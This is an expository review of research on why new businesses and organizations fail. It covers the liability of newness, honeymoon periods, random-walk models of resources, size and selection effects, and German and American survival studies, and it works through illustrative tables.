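A business's initial size was one of the strongest influences on whether it closed. Businesses that began with more capital or more employees closed less often. Those in the commercial register, which lists limited companies and other mostly larger firms, also closed less often than small traders and simple partnerships. Businesses that had started as small as possible and built up gradually disappeared from the market sooner, although many founders recommended this approach to the interviewers.

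But because these characteristics entered through *b*, the model assumed that a limited company and a street trader reach their most dangerous month at the same age. It could show that larger businesses were safer, but not whether they were safe for longer, as an explanation based on starting resources predicts. *An analysis of new firm survival using a hazard function* allows the age of peak risk to differ by size. It fits separate log-logistic models to micro-enterprises and to small and medium-sized firms, using data on 781 manufacturing firms founded in north-east England between 1973 and 2001.

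### Other industries and places

Later researchers fitted the log-logistic curve to new establishments in individual industries. It described them fairly well, though the risks differed considerably between industries. *Does the hazard rate for new plants vary between low- and high-tech industries?*, a study of more than 12,000 American manufacturing plants that opened in 1976, suggests some reasons. Economies of scale went with a lower risk in low-tech industries, while in high-tech industries the risk tended to be higher. Plants that started larger had a lower risk of failure in both.

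The ranking of industries by survival can differ between cities. In Munich, new businesses in manufacturing and construction lasted longer on average than those in trade and services. *Survival Chances of Newly Founded Firms in Berlin* (Mahmood, 1996) used registrations from 1981 to 1990 and found that service businesses had better chances than manufacturers. West Berlin was an enclave for most of that decade, which may have hurt manufacturers more than service businesses. A peak at nine to twelve months in one prosperous region of Germany is therefore weak grounds for expecting the same timing elsewhere.

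Joachim Wagner and his coauthors studied a much longer record, of West German establishments from 1975 to 2006, and found that those up to five years old were much more likely to exit than older ones. The exit rate was lowest at ages 15 to 18 and then rose. They read the high early rate as confirming the liability of newness. However, grouping the first five years together does not show whether the risk is highest on the first day or in the tenth month, and the Munich businesses would also show a higher exit rate in those years than later.

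### Honeymoons

Brüderl and colleagues attributed the delay to the resources founders start with. Hardly anyone gives up after a few days or weeks. Founders close the business once those resources have run out and a trial period has convinced them that it does not work. The researchers called the time before closure a grace period and expected its length to depend on the starting resources.

Fichman and Levinthal (1991), in *Honeymoons and the Liability of Adolescence*, turned this idea into a general theory of relationships. They argued that many relationships begin with a stock of assets, such as money, trust, goodwill, favorable beliefs or psychological commitment. If the first results are bad, this stock keeps the relationship going for a while. They called this period a honeymoon and proposed that a larger stock makes it longer. They thought researchers had missed the delayed peak in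 risk because they relied too heavily on formulas in which risk can only rise or only fall.

Levinthal and Fichman (1988), in *Dynamics of Interorganizational Attachments*, had already found something similar between companies and their auditors. The risk of a break increased as the relationship went on, a pattern called positive duration dependence. A company that has just chosen an auditor has spent time on the choice and expects it to work out, so it is unlikely to start looking again after one disappointing meeting.

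The tangible part of a new organization's stock is its endowment, meaning the money, credit and goodwill it starts with. A café that opens with $40,000 and loses $4,000 a month can pay its bills for ten months. With $80,000, it can pay them for twenty months, even if its coffee is no better.

The founder's commitment works in a similar way, because she has to be convinced that the café is failing before she closes it. Suppose she believes that a good café makes money in two months out of three and a hopeless one in one month out of three. Each bad month halves the odds that her café is good, and each good month doubles them. If she starts at odds of eight to one and will close once the odds are even, she closes after three bad months in a row. If she starts at sixty-four to one, it takes six. An optimist therefore keeps a bad café open longer than a realist with the same bank balance, provided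 the money lasts.

The Munich interviews allow a rough comparison between the effects of an endowment and of ready-made routines. About a quarter of the businesses were complete or partial takeovers, so their founders began with some existing customers, equipment or working habits. Takeovers closed less often than entirely new businesses, but they had no significant advantage once the researchers allowed for starting size, the founder's experience and other differences. Starting size still mattered a great deal. Businesses attached to another firm, such as franchises, closed more often than independent ones, which the researchers had not expected.

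This is a problem for Stinchcombe's argument, since a business that inherits customers and routines should escape much of the danger of being new. It does not refute the argument, because owners may be especially keen to sell a business that is doing badly, and its problems could cancel the benefit of the routines. The founder's previous experience in the industry clearly lowered the risk. That fits Stinchcombe's point about learning roles and suggests that founders bring some of the useful knowledge with them.

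### A random walk with no learning

The honeymoon period explains why risk starts low and then rises, but not why it falls after the peak. On Stinchcombe's account, it would fall because the surviving organizations have learned their roles and won their customers. In a separate 1991 article, Levinthal showed that risk can fall even if organizations learn nothing.

He treated an organization's resources as a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by chance in each period. The organization fails when the resources reach zero. The average movement per period is called the drift, and in this model it stays constant for the organization's whole life, so an old organization is no better at its work than a new one. (Later versions of the model let organizations learn.)

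As a small example, suppose 512 firms each start with 3 units of resources. In every period, each firm gains or loses 1 unit with equal chance, so the drift is zero. No firm can fail in periods 1 or 2, because losing all 3 units takes at least three periods.

After the first period, 256 firms have 4 units and 256 have 2. After the second, 128 have 5 units, 256 have 3 and 128 have 1. In the third period, half of the firms with 1 unit lose it, so 64 of the 512 firms (12.5 percent) fail.

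Of the 448 surviving firms, 192 have 2 units, 192 have 4 and 64 have 6. None can fail in period 4, because none has only 1 unit. A firm that starts with an odd number of units can reach zero only in an odd-numbered period. By the end of period 4, 96 firms have 1 unit left, and half of them fail in period 5. The table continues the count.

| Period | Firms still alive before it | Of these, firms with 1 unit | Failures | Failure risk (%) |
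|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 128 | 64 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 448 | 96 | 48 | 10.7 |
| 7 | 400 | 72 | 36 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 364 | 56 | 28 | 7.7 |

The risk is zero for two periods, jumps to its peak and then falls, although every firm tosses the same fair coin throughout. It falls because unlucky firms leave, and those that remain have, on average, been lucky. The 336 firms that survive period 9 hold an average of about 4.6 units, compared with 3 at the start. No firm has become more skillful, and the total is still 1,536 units, but fewer firms share it.

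The risk of failure still falls over time when firms are more likely to lose than to gain. If every firm has a 60 percent chance of losing a unit each period and a 40 percent chance of gaining one, most firms fail quickly, but the risk falls from 21.6 percent in period 3 to 19.8 percent in period 5, 17.8 percent in period 7 and 16.2 percent in period 9.

A larger endowment delays and lowers the peak. With the fair coin, firms that start with 5 units cannot fail before period 5, when the risk is 3.1 percent. The risk rises to 4.0 percent in period 7 and 4.2 percent in period 9, then falls to 4.1 percent in period 11. The same calculation gives the following peaks for other starting amounts.

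| Units at the start | First period in which a firm can fail | Period of highest risk | Risk in that period (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 | 2.9 |

Doubling the endowment from 3 units to 6 makes the risk of failure peak more than four times as late. Gains and losses partly cancel, so a random walk takes disproportionately longer to cover a greater distance. By contrast, if a café loses the same amount every month, doubling its money only doubles the time it has. Extra capital therefore protects a founder more when the business has good and bad months in roughly equal number than when it loses money steadily.

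The same arithmetic applies to the founder's doubts about her café. Odds of eight to one must halve three times to become even, so she starts with 3 units of belief, and each month adds or removes one. Her belief tends to rise if the café is good and fall if it is hopeless, but she can still close a good café after an unlucky start.

*Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* cites Levinthal's model among those in which chance produces patterns that researchers had attributed to systematic causes. Under the model, researchers cannot infer better routines from a falling failure rate, because the rate would fall even without them. The model does not show that real organizations fail to learn. A hospital probably does admit patients more smoothly in its tenth year than in its first.

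In the example, a firm with 1 unit left has a 50 percent chance of failing in the next period, whether it is two periods old or twenty. Age predicts failure only because older firms tend to have more units. Researchers can test the model by measuring how many units each organization currently has. If the model is right, adding age should not improve the prediction.

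## Separating age from size and from selection (1986–2013)

Levinthal's random walk gave one reason to doubt that a falling failure rate shows organizations maturing. Two simpler objections apply to almost every study of age. Young organizations are mostly small, so their higher failure rate may be due to size rather than age. The weakest organizations also tend to fail first, so a cohort's failure rate can decline even if none of its members improves. Nearly all the research on these objections measured exit, and none recorded accidents or other harm.

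### The liability of smallness

In 1986, Howard Aldrich and Ellen Auster argued that small organizations run a higher risk of failure whatever their age, which is known as the liability of smallness. Fackler, Schnabel and Wagner list the usual reasons in *Establishment exits in Germany* (2012). Small firms have more trouble borrowing money and finding qualified workers, have higher costs, and cannot spread a loss over several lines of business. Better managers may also end up running larger firms, in which case size is partly a sign of good management.

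Large establishments exit much less often than establishments in general. In West Germany, 5.63 percent of all private establishments exited in 1975 and 8.95 percent in 2006, compared with 0.66 and 1.09 percent of those with more than 100 employees. After allowing for age, industry, workforce, local unemployment and the year, Fackler and colleagues found that an establishment with one to three employees was 9.4 percentage points more likely to exit in a given year than one with 20 to 49.

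That figure is probably too high. An establishment's identification number can disappear from the records because the business changes its owner or legal form. The German researchers catch most such cases by checking whether the staff reappear together under another number, but the check means little when there are only two or three employees. For larger establishments, where the check works, the risk still clearly falls as size increases.

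Some of the extra exits among small firms are also voluntary. A German study by Dietmar Harhoff and colleagues (1998) separated voluntary closures from forced ones. Larger firms were less likely to close voluntarily, but the risk of forced closure did not fall steadily with size.

### Credit unions and life insurers

Age and size usually rise together, so researchers have to track changes in each organization's size to isolate the effect of age. Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, points out that tests of the liability of newness have not always done this. The 1983 estimates allowed for size and still showed risk falling with age, but the result changed when researchers updated each organization's size as it grew or shrank.

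In 1994, David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan separated the effects of age and size for credit unions in New York City. A credit union is a financial cooperative that takes deposits from its members and lends to them. Among credit unions of the same size, older ones were more likely to fail. A summary of the project by Hannan, West and Barron states that the conventional view of age and mortality misses the importance of size. It attributes the failures of older credit unions to some of them becoming inflexible.

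An invented example shows how the effect of age can change direction. Suppose a city has 1,000 young credit unions and 1,000 old ones.

| | Young: number | Young: failure rate (%) | Old: number | Old: failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 10.0 | 300 | 12.0 |
| Large | 100 | 2.0 | 700 | 4.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 9.2 | 1,000 | 6.4 |

In both size groups, the old credit unions fail more often than the young ones. Overall they fail less often, because most of them are large and large credit unions fail less often. A saver who knows only each credit union's age should choose an old one. If she also knows their sizes, she should choose a large young one.

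In 1997, James Ranger-Moore found a much bigger reversal among New York life insurers. With size held constant, the part of the failure risk that depended on age was about four times as high for a ten-year-old company as for a one-year-old, and about fifteen times as high for a 100-year-old, which is roughly a quadrupling for each tenfold increase in age.

Barron, West and Hannan went too far when they suggested that the evidence might be strong enough to drop the liability of newness altogether. Credit unions grow as they age, partly because people come to trust them, so growth is one way age protects them. Holding size constant removes that benefit from the estimate but leaves in any harm that age does. It is a bit like asking whether exercise prevents heart attacks while comparing only people with the same blood pressure. If Ranger-Moore's figures described the whole effect of age, brand-new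 companies would be by far the safest, but closure records generally show the opposite.

Holding size constant also means comparing organizations that have grown at different rates. A credit union with 80 members after twenty years has grown little, while a new one with 80 members may soon have 800. The older one's higher risk of failure may come from whatever stopped it growing.

Many firms also shrink before they close, so their small size is partly a symptom of coming failure. Fackler and colleagues cite research showing that employment in new German firms that closed was already growing more slowly up to three years beforehand. This pattern may be one reason why a 1995 study by José Mata and colleagues found that a firm's current size predicts exit better than its starting size.

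Studies that controlled for size still disagreed about how age affects the risk of failure. Hannan and colleagues (1998), in *Organizational Mortality in European and American Automobile Industries Part I*, surveyed 18 studies that allowed for changing size. According to Fackler and colleagues, the survey found that the risk fell with age in five studies, rose and then fell in four, and rose in nine. In their own work on car makers, Hannan and colleagues let the effect of age differ between small and large firms and found complicated patterns. If the risk falls with age for small firms but rises for large ones, for example, a single estimate for all firms will depend on how many of each are in the sample.

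### A cohort in which nobody improves

The objection about selection applies even if all firms are the same size. Suppose 1,000 firms open in the same year. Half are weak, with a 30 percent chance of failing each year, and half are strong, with a 5 percent chance. These chances stay the same as the firms age.

| Year | Weak firms at start of year | Strong firms at start of year | Weak firms' share (%) | Failure rate during year (%) |
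|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 350 | 475 | 42.4 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 407 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 315 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The cohort's failure rate falls by almost two-thirds in ten years because the weak firms disappear, even though no firm has learned anything or gained loyal customers. In the tenth year, a weak firm still has a 30 percent chance of failing, but only about 20 weak firms are left, so the rate for the whole cohort is close to the strong firms' 5 percent.

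If *h* is this year's failure rate and *V* is the variance of the individual risks among the firms still open, next year's rate is

*h* − *V* / (1 − *h*).

In the first year, every firm's risk is 12.5 percentage points away from the average, so *V* is 0.125², or 0.0156. The second-year rate is therefore 0.175 − 0.0156 / 0.825 = 0.156, as in the table. Under the formula, the rate falls faster when the firms differ more in risk, and it stops falling once only one kind is left.

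Selection can also make a cohort appear to mature while every firm in it gets worse. If each firm's yearly risk of failure rose by one percentage point after the first year, to 31 and 6 percent, the cohort's failure rate would still drop from 17.5 to 16.6 percent.

This is the problem of unobserved heterogeneity. If the data recorded which firms were weak, a researcher could plot weak and strong firms separately and see that neither group's failure rate changed with age. But researchers usually have only opening and closing dates and a few facts about each firm, such as its industry. Other weaknesses, such as a bad location or a careless owner, can then look like an effect of age.

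### Jovanovic's model

In the example, firms fail by chance at fixed rates. In 1982 the economist Boyan Jovanovic explained why the rate at which owners choose to close their firms might fall as the firms age, even if each firm's quality is fixed. Owners enter the market without knowing how efficient their firms are, and they learn from each year's results, which also depend partly on luck. Those who find that their firms are efficient expand and stay, while the others shrink and leave.

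A simple version of the learning works as follows. The owner starts with a belief based on how firms like hers usually do, and gradually gives more weight to her own record. After *n* years, the weight on that record is

*n* / (*n* + *k*),

where *k* is the variance of yearly luck divided by the variance of quality among new firms. If luck varies four times as much as quality, *k* is 4. The owner then gives her own record a weight of 20 percent after one year, 50 percent after four and 80 percent after sixteen.

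Each new result also matters less as the record gets longer. The first year's result makes up 20 percent of the owner's estimate, but by the sixteenth year the latest result makes up only 5 percent. One terrible year can persuade the owner of a new restaurant that she should never have opened it, but after fifteen good years she would probably blame bad luck. Most owners who change their minds and close therefore do so early.

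The model can also produce a delayed peak in risk. Another year's results are worth more to an owner who knows little about her firm, so she may put up with a bad first year to find out whether the second is better.

Jovanovic's firms learn only how efficient they already are, whereas Stinchcombe's new clinic becomes better at running a clinic. Advice and training would therefore help the clinic improve sooner, but in Jovanovic's model they would at most help an inefficient owner give up earlier.

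### Telling selection from learning

Researchers cannot tell from opening and closing dates alone whether firms improve with age or the weaker ones close first, however many firms they study. Suppose a second cohort had 1,000 identical firms that really did improve, so that each one's risk of closing was 17.5 percent in the first year, 15.6 percent in the second and so on down the table. Its expected number of closures each year would be exactly the same as the mixed cohort's. Researchers therefore need either more information about the firms or an extra assumption.

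One approach is to measure the differences between organizations directly. Ruef collected data on 766 businesses founded between 1945 and 1999, paying particular attention to what their founders brought and did. He argued that the apparent effects of age might weaken or even disappear once researchers account for a firm's access to money, how slowly it changes, and its founders' efforts to win support. His argument also helps explain why newness seems to matter so little for trade associations, which often start in a member organization's offices and have little to set up, so founding one causes little disruption. But researchers can't measure every difference, so any remaining decline in failure rates with age could still come from something nobody recorded.

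Another approach assumes that hidden quality follows a particular distribution and estimates its spread together with the effect of age. Hannan's union study belongs to this group, and it still found that failure rates fell with age after allowing for unobserved differences. Researchers cannot fully test the assumption with the data, and choosing a different distribution can change the estimated effect of age.

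A third approach is to follow the resources that keep an organization alive. Levinthal did this in 1991 by estimating the average yearly change in his random walk from data on a real population. In *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos stress how strange the result was. A standard hazard curve fitted to the population showed a liability of newness, but the random walk suggested that individual organizations faced a liability of aging. The population's failure rate fell with age because of which organizations had survived.

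Le Mens and colleagues use this result to reinterpret the findings on size. If organizations with few resources fail early, the average size of the survivors goes up, even if every organization is slowly losing resources. Size then roughly indicates how many resources an organization has left. Holding size constant removes some of the selection, which can reveal a harmful effect of age that selection had hidden. This reading is more favorable to the credit union study than the objection about growth is. Both can be partly right, and an estimate of the age effect at constant size cannot by itself show how much of the reversal comes from each.

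Jovanovic's model suggests a further check. If a firm's quality is fixed, its first-year results should still help predict its performance many years later, because they reflect that same quality, but if the firm has become better at its work, those results should become less informative over time. This check requires yearly performance records from the firm's start, which small shops are unlikely to have.

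### Senescence and obsolescence

The credit union result also raised the question of why an organization would become more likely to fail as it ages. Barron, West and Hannan distinguished two processes. The first, senescence, is internal. An organization accumulates rules, past investments it is reluctant to abandon, and leaders who are hard to remove, until it works less well than it used to. For example, a credit union might require six signatures for a car loan because it added one after each of five past mistakes.

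Obsolescence comes from a growing mismatch between an organization and its surroundings. Suppose a credit union serves the workers of a typewriter factory. It approves loans in a day and makes few mistakes, but the factory employs fewer people each year. The credit union's age is harmful only because its surroundings have changed since its founding and it hasn't adapted.

If an organization's surroundings stay the same, its risk of failure keeps rising under senescence but not under obsolescence, so the two can in principle be told apart. But Ruef notes that researchers often have no measure of how fast the surroundings are changing. He also raises a third possibility, that old organizations are most at risk when they try to change, which fits the Finnish newspaper results.

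Le Mens and colleagues define obsolescence more precisely. In their account, customers' tastes change at a certain speed, and an organization's capacity to follow them shrinks with age. Obsolescence begins when that capacity falls permanently below the speed of change. For example, if tastes move 1 unit a year and an organization can at first move 3 units a year but loses a tenth of its remaining capacity annually, it starts to fall behind after about ten and a half years. If tastes move half as fast, it starts to fall behind after about seventeen. Failure comes later, because the organization must first drift some distance from its customers and then use up its reserves.

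*Paradise Lost?* (2009), a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, tries to separate these processes. It distinguishes the age of a commune from the age of its design, since a new commune can follow a very old plan. The results strongly support both maturation and senescence in individual communes, with weaker evidence that communes suffered because their designs had become obsolete. Maturation can therefore lower an organization's risk of failure while senescence raises it, and the hazard rate shows only the net effect.

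Evidence from businesses gives obsolescence a larger role. In 2003, Stewart Thornhill and Raphael Amit compared the reasons for 339 Canadian bankruptcies. Fackler and colleagues report that a lack of management skill was a more common reason among the young firms, while changes in the firms' surroundings were a more common reason among the older ones. The study suggests that young and old firms fail for different reasons, but it cannot show which are more likely to fail, because it included only firms that had failed.

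Performance can also decline in firms that survive. Loderer, a finance scholar at the University of Bern, found that listed companies do best when they are young and start to underperform the median firm in their industry roughly 15 years after listing. Their profits and sales growth fall while their costs rise, and sample selection does not explain the decline. But companies that reach the stock market are unusual, and they are typically 37 years past incorporation by the time they fall behind.

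### Strategy and logic

The effect of age on a firm can depend on its strategy. Henderson (1999), in *Firm strategy and age dependence*, treated newness, adolescence and obsolescence as patterns that might each apply to only some firms. He compared firms that developed proprietary technology with firms that built products to open standards. The proprietary firms were less likely to survive their early years, when they were still looking for customers, but those that became established later grew faster.

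If Henderson had pooled the two groups without recording their strategies, the early failures of proprietary firms would have contributed to a general decline in risk with age, and the difference between the groups would have gone unnoticed. The result also shows that a single measure of success can mislead, because open-standards firms did better on survival while proprietary firms did better on later growth.

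By 1998 the field had a separate theory for each pattern, and it was hard to tell whether they contradicted one another. In *Rethinking Age Dependence in Organizational Mortality*, Hannan (1998) translated these theories into formal logic using the concepts of endowment, imprinting, inertia, capability (how well an organization does its work) and position (its standing relative to others).

He showed that each pattern follows from particular assumptions about these five things, within two broad formal frameworks. If capability and position improve with age and nothing offsets these gains, risk falls from the start. If an endowment also protects the organization for its first year or two, risk peaks later. If an organization is imprinted with the habits of its founding years and cannot change them as its environment changes, its risk eventually rises.

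The exercise showed that coherent theories can produce a failure risk that falls with age, rises with age, or rises and then falls. Finding one of these patterns in a population therefore does not refute the theories behind the others. Researchers still needed evidence to determine which assumptions hold for newspapers or life insurers. Le Mens and colleagues later criticized this line of work for assuming that obsolescence begins at the same age in every organization in a population.

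### What remains of the age effect in West Germany

One of the largest tests of whether age matters apart from size uses West German records covering a random half of all establishments with at least one employee in the social security system. Between 1975 and 2006, the yearly exit rate was six to nine percentage points higher for establishments up to five years old than for older ones. After controlling for size and other factors, the gap for 1985–2006 was 5.1 points. These controls therefore reduce the gap but leave more than half of it.

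Fackler and colleagues then estimated a separate effect for each year of age, using exits from 2001 to 2006. In its first year, an establishment was about 12 percentage points more likely to exit than an otherwise similar one over 25 years old. By age six there was no significant difference. The risk was lowest between ages 15 and 18, when it was 1.3 to 1.4 points below that of the oldest group.

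With size held constant, these data show both a liability of newness and a liability of aging, but the liability of newness is much larger. The fall from the first year to the low point is about 13 percentage points, roughly ten times the later rise. This result differs greatly from Ranger-Moore's for insurers. New York life insurance in earlier times may have been different from German shops and workshops, or the statistical treatment of size may explain much of the contrast. The German model sorts establishments into broad size classes, so an office with one employee counts as the same size as an office with three, and some of the remaining effect of youth could still be an effect of smallness.

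Being small also added more to the risk of exit for young establishments than for older ones. Among establishments more than five years old, those with one to three employees were 8.2 percentage points more likely to exit than those with 20 to 49, compared with 12.3 points among young establishments. High local unemployment also raised the risk more for young establishments, and a skilled workforce lowered it more. These results fit Stinchcombe's account, in which a new organization has fewer established routines and relationships to rely on, but they would also appear if the young group contained more weak firms.

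If each firm's risk is fixed, the departure of weak firms can only lower a cohort's failure rate. This selection could therefore explain much of the steep early fall in the German curve, even after controlling for size. It cannot explain the rise after age 18, which must come from a change in the establishments or their surroundings, or from differences between establishments founded in different years. Differences between founding years look less likely because Yvonne Schindele and Antje Weyh, who followed start-up cohorts from 1976 to 2004 in the same records, also found risk rising after about 18 years.

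The German records count every closure as an exit, even when a profitable shop closes because its owner retires, so the late rise still does not necessarily mean that the businesses had become rigid or out of date.

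## How learning and starting capital explain the conflicting results (2011–2026)

By 2010, some researchers had reported that the risk of failure falls with age, others that it peaks after a delay, and others that it rises in later life. Each pattern had its own theory. In *Founding Conditions, Learning, and Organizational Life Chances* (2011), Gaël Le Mens, Michael Hannan and László Pólos tried to explain all three with a single model. A few years later, Tiantian Yang and Howard Aldrich argued that part of the conflict arose because studies began tracking organizations too late. Both lines of work examined survival and did not measure harm to anybody.

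### A random walk with learning

Le Mens and colleagues took Levinthal's random walk, in which an organization fails when its resources run out, and let the organization get better at its work. Its capital follows

κ(*t*) = κ(*t* − 1) + μ(*t*) + ε(*t*).

Here κ(*t*) is the organization's capital at the end of period *t*. Its expected performance, μ(*t*), is the amount it would gain or lose in that period with average luck, and ε(*t*) is luck. The organization fails when κ reaches zero. In Levinthal's version μ stays the same for life, but here it rises with age as the organization learns.

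Suppose a brewpub starts with 10 units of capital and has μ(*t*) = −1 + 0.1*t*. With average luck it loses 0.9 units in the first period, 0.8 in the second and nothing in the tenth, and after that it makes money. Its expected capital after *t* periods is

10 − 0.95*t* + 0.05*t*².

The brewpub's average capital falls to 5.5 units by period 9, stays there in period 10, and is back at 10 by period 19. The brewpub is most likely to fail some time after it opens, when early losses have used up much of its capital and it has had time for a run of bad luck. The formula's average ignores failure, so it includes later gains that a brewpub that runs out of capital in period 8 would never make.

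For a firm that starts by losing about *a* units a period and improves by *b* each period, expected capital falls by *a*²/(2*b*) − *a*/2 before it recovers. In the example, that is 4.5 units. If the brewpub learned twice as fast, the fall would be only 2 units. If its starting losses were twice as large (*a* = 2) and it learned at the original speed, it would have to survive a fall of 19 units, and with average luck it would run out of money in the seventh period. Larger early losses use up more capital each period and also take longer to end.

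The model can produce several age patterns. The risk of failure falls with age if early performance is good, but peaks after a delay if early performance is poor and then improves. An example with three groups of 3,125 firms shows both patterns. Every firm starts with 3 units of capital, and in each period luck changes that capital by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 units, with equal chance. On average, firms in the first group break even for two periods, gain 1 unit in each of the next two, and gain 2 in the fifth. The second group learns at the same speed from a worse start, with average changes of −1, −1, 0, 0 and 1. The third group has the same bad start and never improves.

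| Period | Good start, learning: failure risk (%) | Poor start, learning: failure risk (%) | Poor start, no learning: failure risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 18.6 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 11.9 | 26.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 24.9 |

The first two groups have the same capital, luck and speed of learning, and even the same risk in the first period. But one shows a liability of newness and the other a liability of adolescence. After five periods, 66 percent of the firms with a good start are still open, compared with 38 percent of those with a poor start.

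As in Levinthal's version, the risk also rises and then falls in the group that learns nothing, but learning makes the fall much steeper.

### Competition at founding

An organization's early performance depends partly on how much competition it faces when it opens. A brewpub that opens in a town with no others can sell mediocre beer while it learns to brew. If the town already has six, customers compare its beer with better beer from the start, and it loses money until it catches up. Intense competition at founding can therefore delay the peak in the risk of failure, or make the risk keep rising if the losses last long enough.

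Le Mens and colleagues tested the theory on American microbreweries and brewpubs. The test requires many organizations of the same kind that opened under different amounts of competition, and small brewers in the United States fit that description. Averaging over all the brewers could hide the pattern, because a group whose risk falls from the start can cancel out a group whose risk rises at first.

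A difference between breweries founded in crowded years and those founded in quiet years would still have more than one possible explanation. A craze for craft beer may attract founders who know little about brewing, which would make breweries from crowded years do worse. Lenders may also be more generous during a craze, which would give the same breweries more capital and delay their failures. To show that learning is responsible, researchers would need yearly results for each brewery to see whether its performance improved.

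The model makes the older disputes less puzzling. Risk peaked after nine to twelve months for the Munich founders, but seemed to fall from the start for the newspapers. The same process could have produced both patterns if the two groups differed in how much capital they started with, how badly they did at first and how fast they improved. But the model can fit almost any curve after the fact, so it is testable only where somebody measures capital or early performance separately from survival.

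### When an organization's life begins

All of this assumes that researchers know when period 1 is. Most of them took an organization's date of birth from a register, a directory or a payroll record. Aldrich and Yang (2012), in *What Did Stinchcombe Really Mean?*, complained that research on entrepreneurship had ignored Stinchcombe's emphasis on organizations that are still being put together. In their view, the struggle he described begins well before an organization appears in any such record.

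How much a register misses depends on the country. Yang and Aldrich (2012), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, cite research in which only 26 percent of new American ventures had registered with a government agency. In Sweden, dealing with the authorities was the first step for most new ventures. One month after registration, a Swedish business may therefore be a month old and an American one a year old. This may partly explain why the estimates they collected of five-year survival among new ventures range from 20 to 70 percent.

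Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *“The liability of newness” revisited*, started the clock at the first thing a founder did to create the business. They used the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics II, for which interviewers screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who were trying to start a business. The interviewers then went back to them every year until 2011 and asked in which month they had taken each of about fifty steps, such as buying materials or making the first sale. The analysis covers 1,030 ventures. (The paper says that it dropped 118 of an original 1,214, which would leave 1,096, and it does not account for the other 66.)

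The ventures were already under way when the interviewers found them, so Yang and Aldrich corrected for left truncation.

They found that the monthly hazard rate fell steadily, from 0.031 at the first founding activity to 0.015 by month 40, with no delayed peak. If the decline was roughly even, about 60 percent of ventures had ended by month 40. Only 47 percent of the sampled ventures ended during the whole study, partly because the sample leaves out ventures that ended before an interviewer could find them.

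The paper gives the starting risk as 0.031 but, a few lines later, gives 0.026 as the highest rate in the results. If the curve falls throughout, they can't both be right. The direction of the result is the same either way, but the size of the gap with earlier research depends on which figure is correct.

Yang and Aldrich compare their figure with a peak of 0.018 in Munich and conclude that ventures observed from the start face a much greater liability of newness than registered firms. The risk is 72 percent higher than in Munich using 0.031, and 44 percent higher using 0.026. But their 2012 review reports a peak of 0.023 for the simple tradesmen in the Munich data, who are probably the closest match to the American ventures, more than half of which had a single owner. The 0.026 figure is only 13 percent higher than that peak, and the two studies are from different countries and about twenty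 years apart.

The difference is much bigger at the beginning, when one would expect the choice of starting date to matter most. The Munich rate started at about 0.0075 a month, a quarter of the American starting rate.

But starting to measure later does not by itself explain why the risk of failure rose in the Munich study. If the risk falls from the first founding activity onward, it should still be falling when a researcher starts observing six months later. Something must keep the risk low just after registration, and one candidate is the founder's fresh commitment, as in the honeymoon theory. The risk could then fall from conception and also dip for a while after each big commitment, and both studies would be right for the starting points they used.

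The American curve may be less smooth in its first months than it appears. Researchers found few ventures within weeks of their first activity, so the earliest part of the curve rests on fewer cases. The published curve also averages each month with its neighbors, which could flatten a brief dip or peak. And founders had to remember when they began, which is hard if the business grew out of a hobby.

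The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, making new ventures look more fragile than they are. To keep out established firms, the survey excluded any business that had already had stable positive cash flow for more than six months. This removed about a fifth of those that otherwise qualified, and some were probably young businesses that had succeeded quickly.

### An attempt or an organization

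The statistics rest on different definitions of an organization. Suppose a man spends three weekends pricing ovens for a bakery, decides he can't afford it and goes back to his job. The 2017 study would count this as an organization's death, whereas the Munich researchers left out people who never started trading. Singh and Lumsden also held that an attempt to organize is not yet a founding.

Yang and Aldrich reply that Stinchcombe was writing about the founding process, including how people raise money and weigh their chances. Researchers who wait until an organization is visible miss the ones whose founders never managed to assemble them, which are the clearest examples of failures caused by newness. Only 49 percent of the ventures in Yang and Aldrich's sample were registered with a government agency, so an official list would have missed about half.

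This is a good reason to study attempts, but I think it is a weaker reason to treat their failure rate as a test of his four weaknesses. Two of the four, unsettled roles and a lack of trust among strangers, require more than one person, and the would-be baker works alone. He may give up simply because he has learned what an oven costs, much as owners in Jovanovic's model learn how good their business is.

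The right starting date for measuring failure depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to leave a job to start a business needs to know the risk from the first step. A bank lending to a business that already has staff and customers needs to know the risk from that point on, and would overestimate it by counting the high failure rate among businesses still being planned.

### What founders did after they started

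The monthly records also let Yang and Aldrich compare what founders started with and what they did later. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares ventures of the same age and estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the hazard rate. A characteristic with coefficient *β* multiplies the hazard rate by exp(*β*). An agreement about who owns how much of the venture has a coefficient of −0.571, so ventures with one have a 44 percent lower hazard rate (exp(−0.571) ≈ 0.56).

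The table gives the results for later activities. The third column comes from a model that includes all the activities, and the last column comes from models that each include only one kind.

| Later activity | Ventures that did it (%) | Coefficient, all activities included | Hazard rate lower by (%) | Lower by, with only activities of the same kind included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared a business plan | 74 | −0.258 | 23 | 26 |
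| Signed an ownership agreement | 12 | −0.571 | 44 | 46 |
| Hired an accountant | 40 | −0.331 | 28 | 32 |
| Retained a lawyer | 27 | −0.287 | 25 | 29 |
| Joined a trade association | 23 | −0.364 | 31 | 38 |
| Registered with a government agency | 49 | −0.158 | 15 (not significant) | 27 |

Yang and Aldrich treat the first four as signs that a venture was developing routines, and the last two as recognition by outsiders. A listing with Dun & Bradstreet made no significant difference. They say the effects shrink only slightly when all the activities are included, which is true of most, but the estimate for registration halves and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Registration looked useful on its own partly because founders who register also tend to hire accountants and lawyers.

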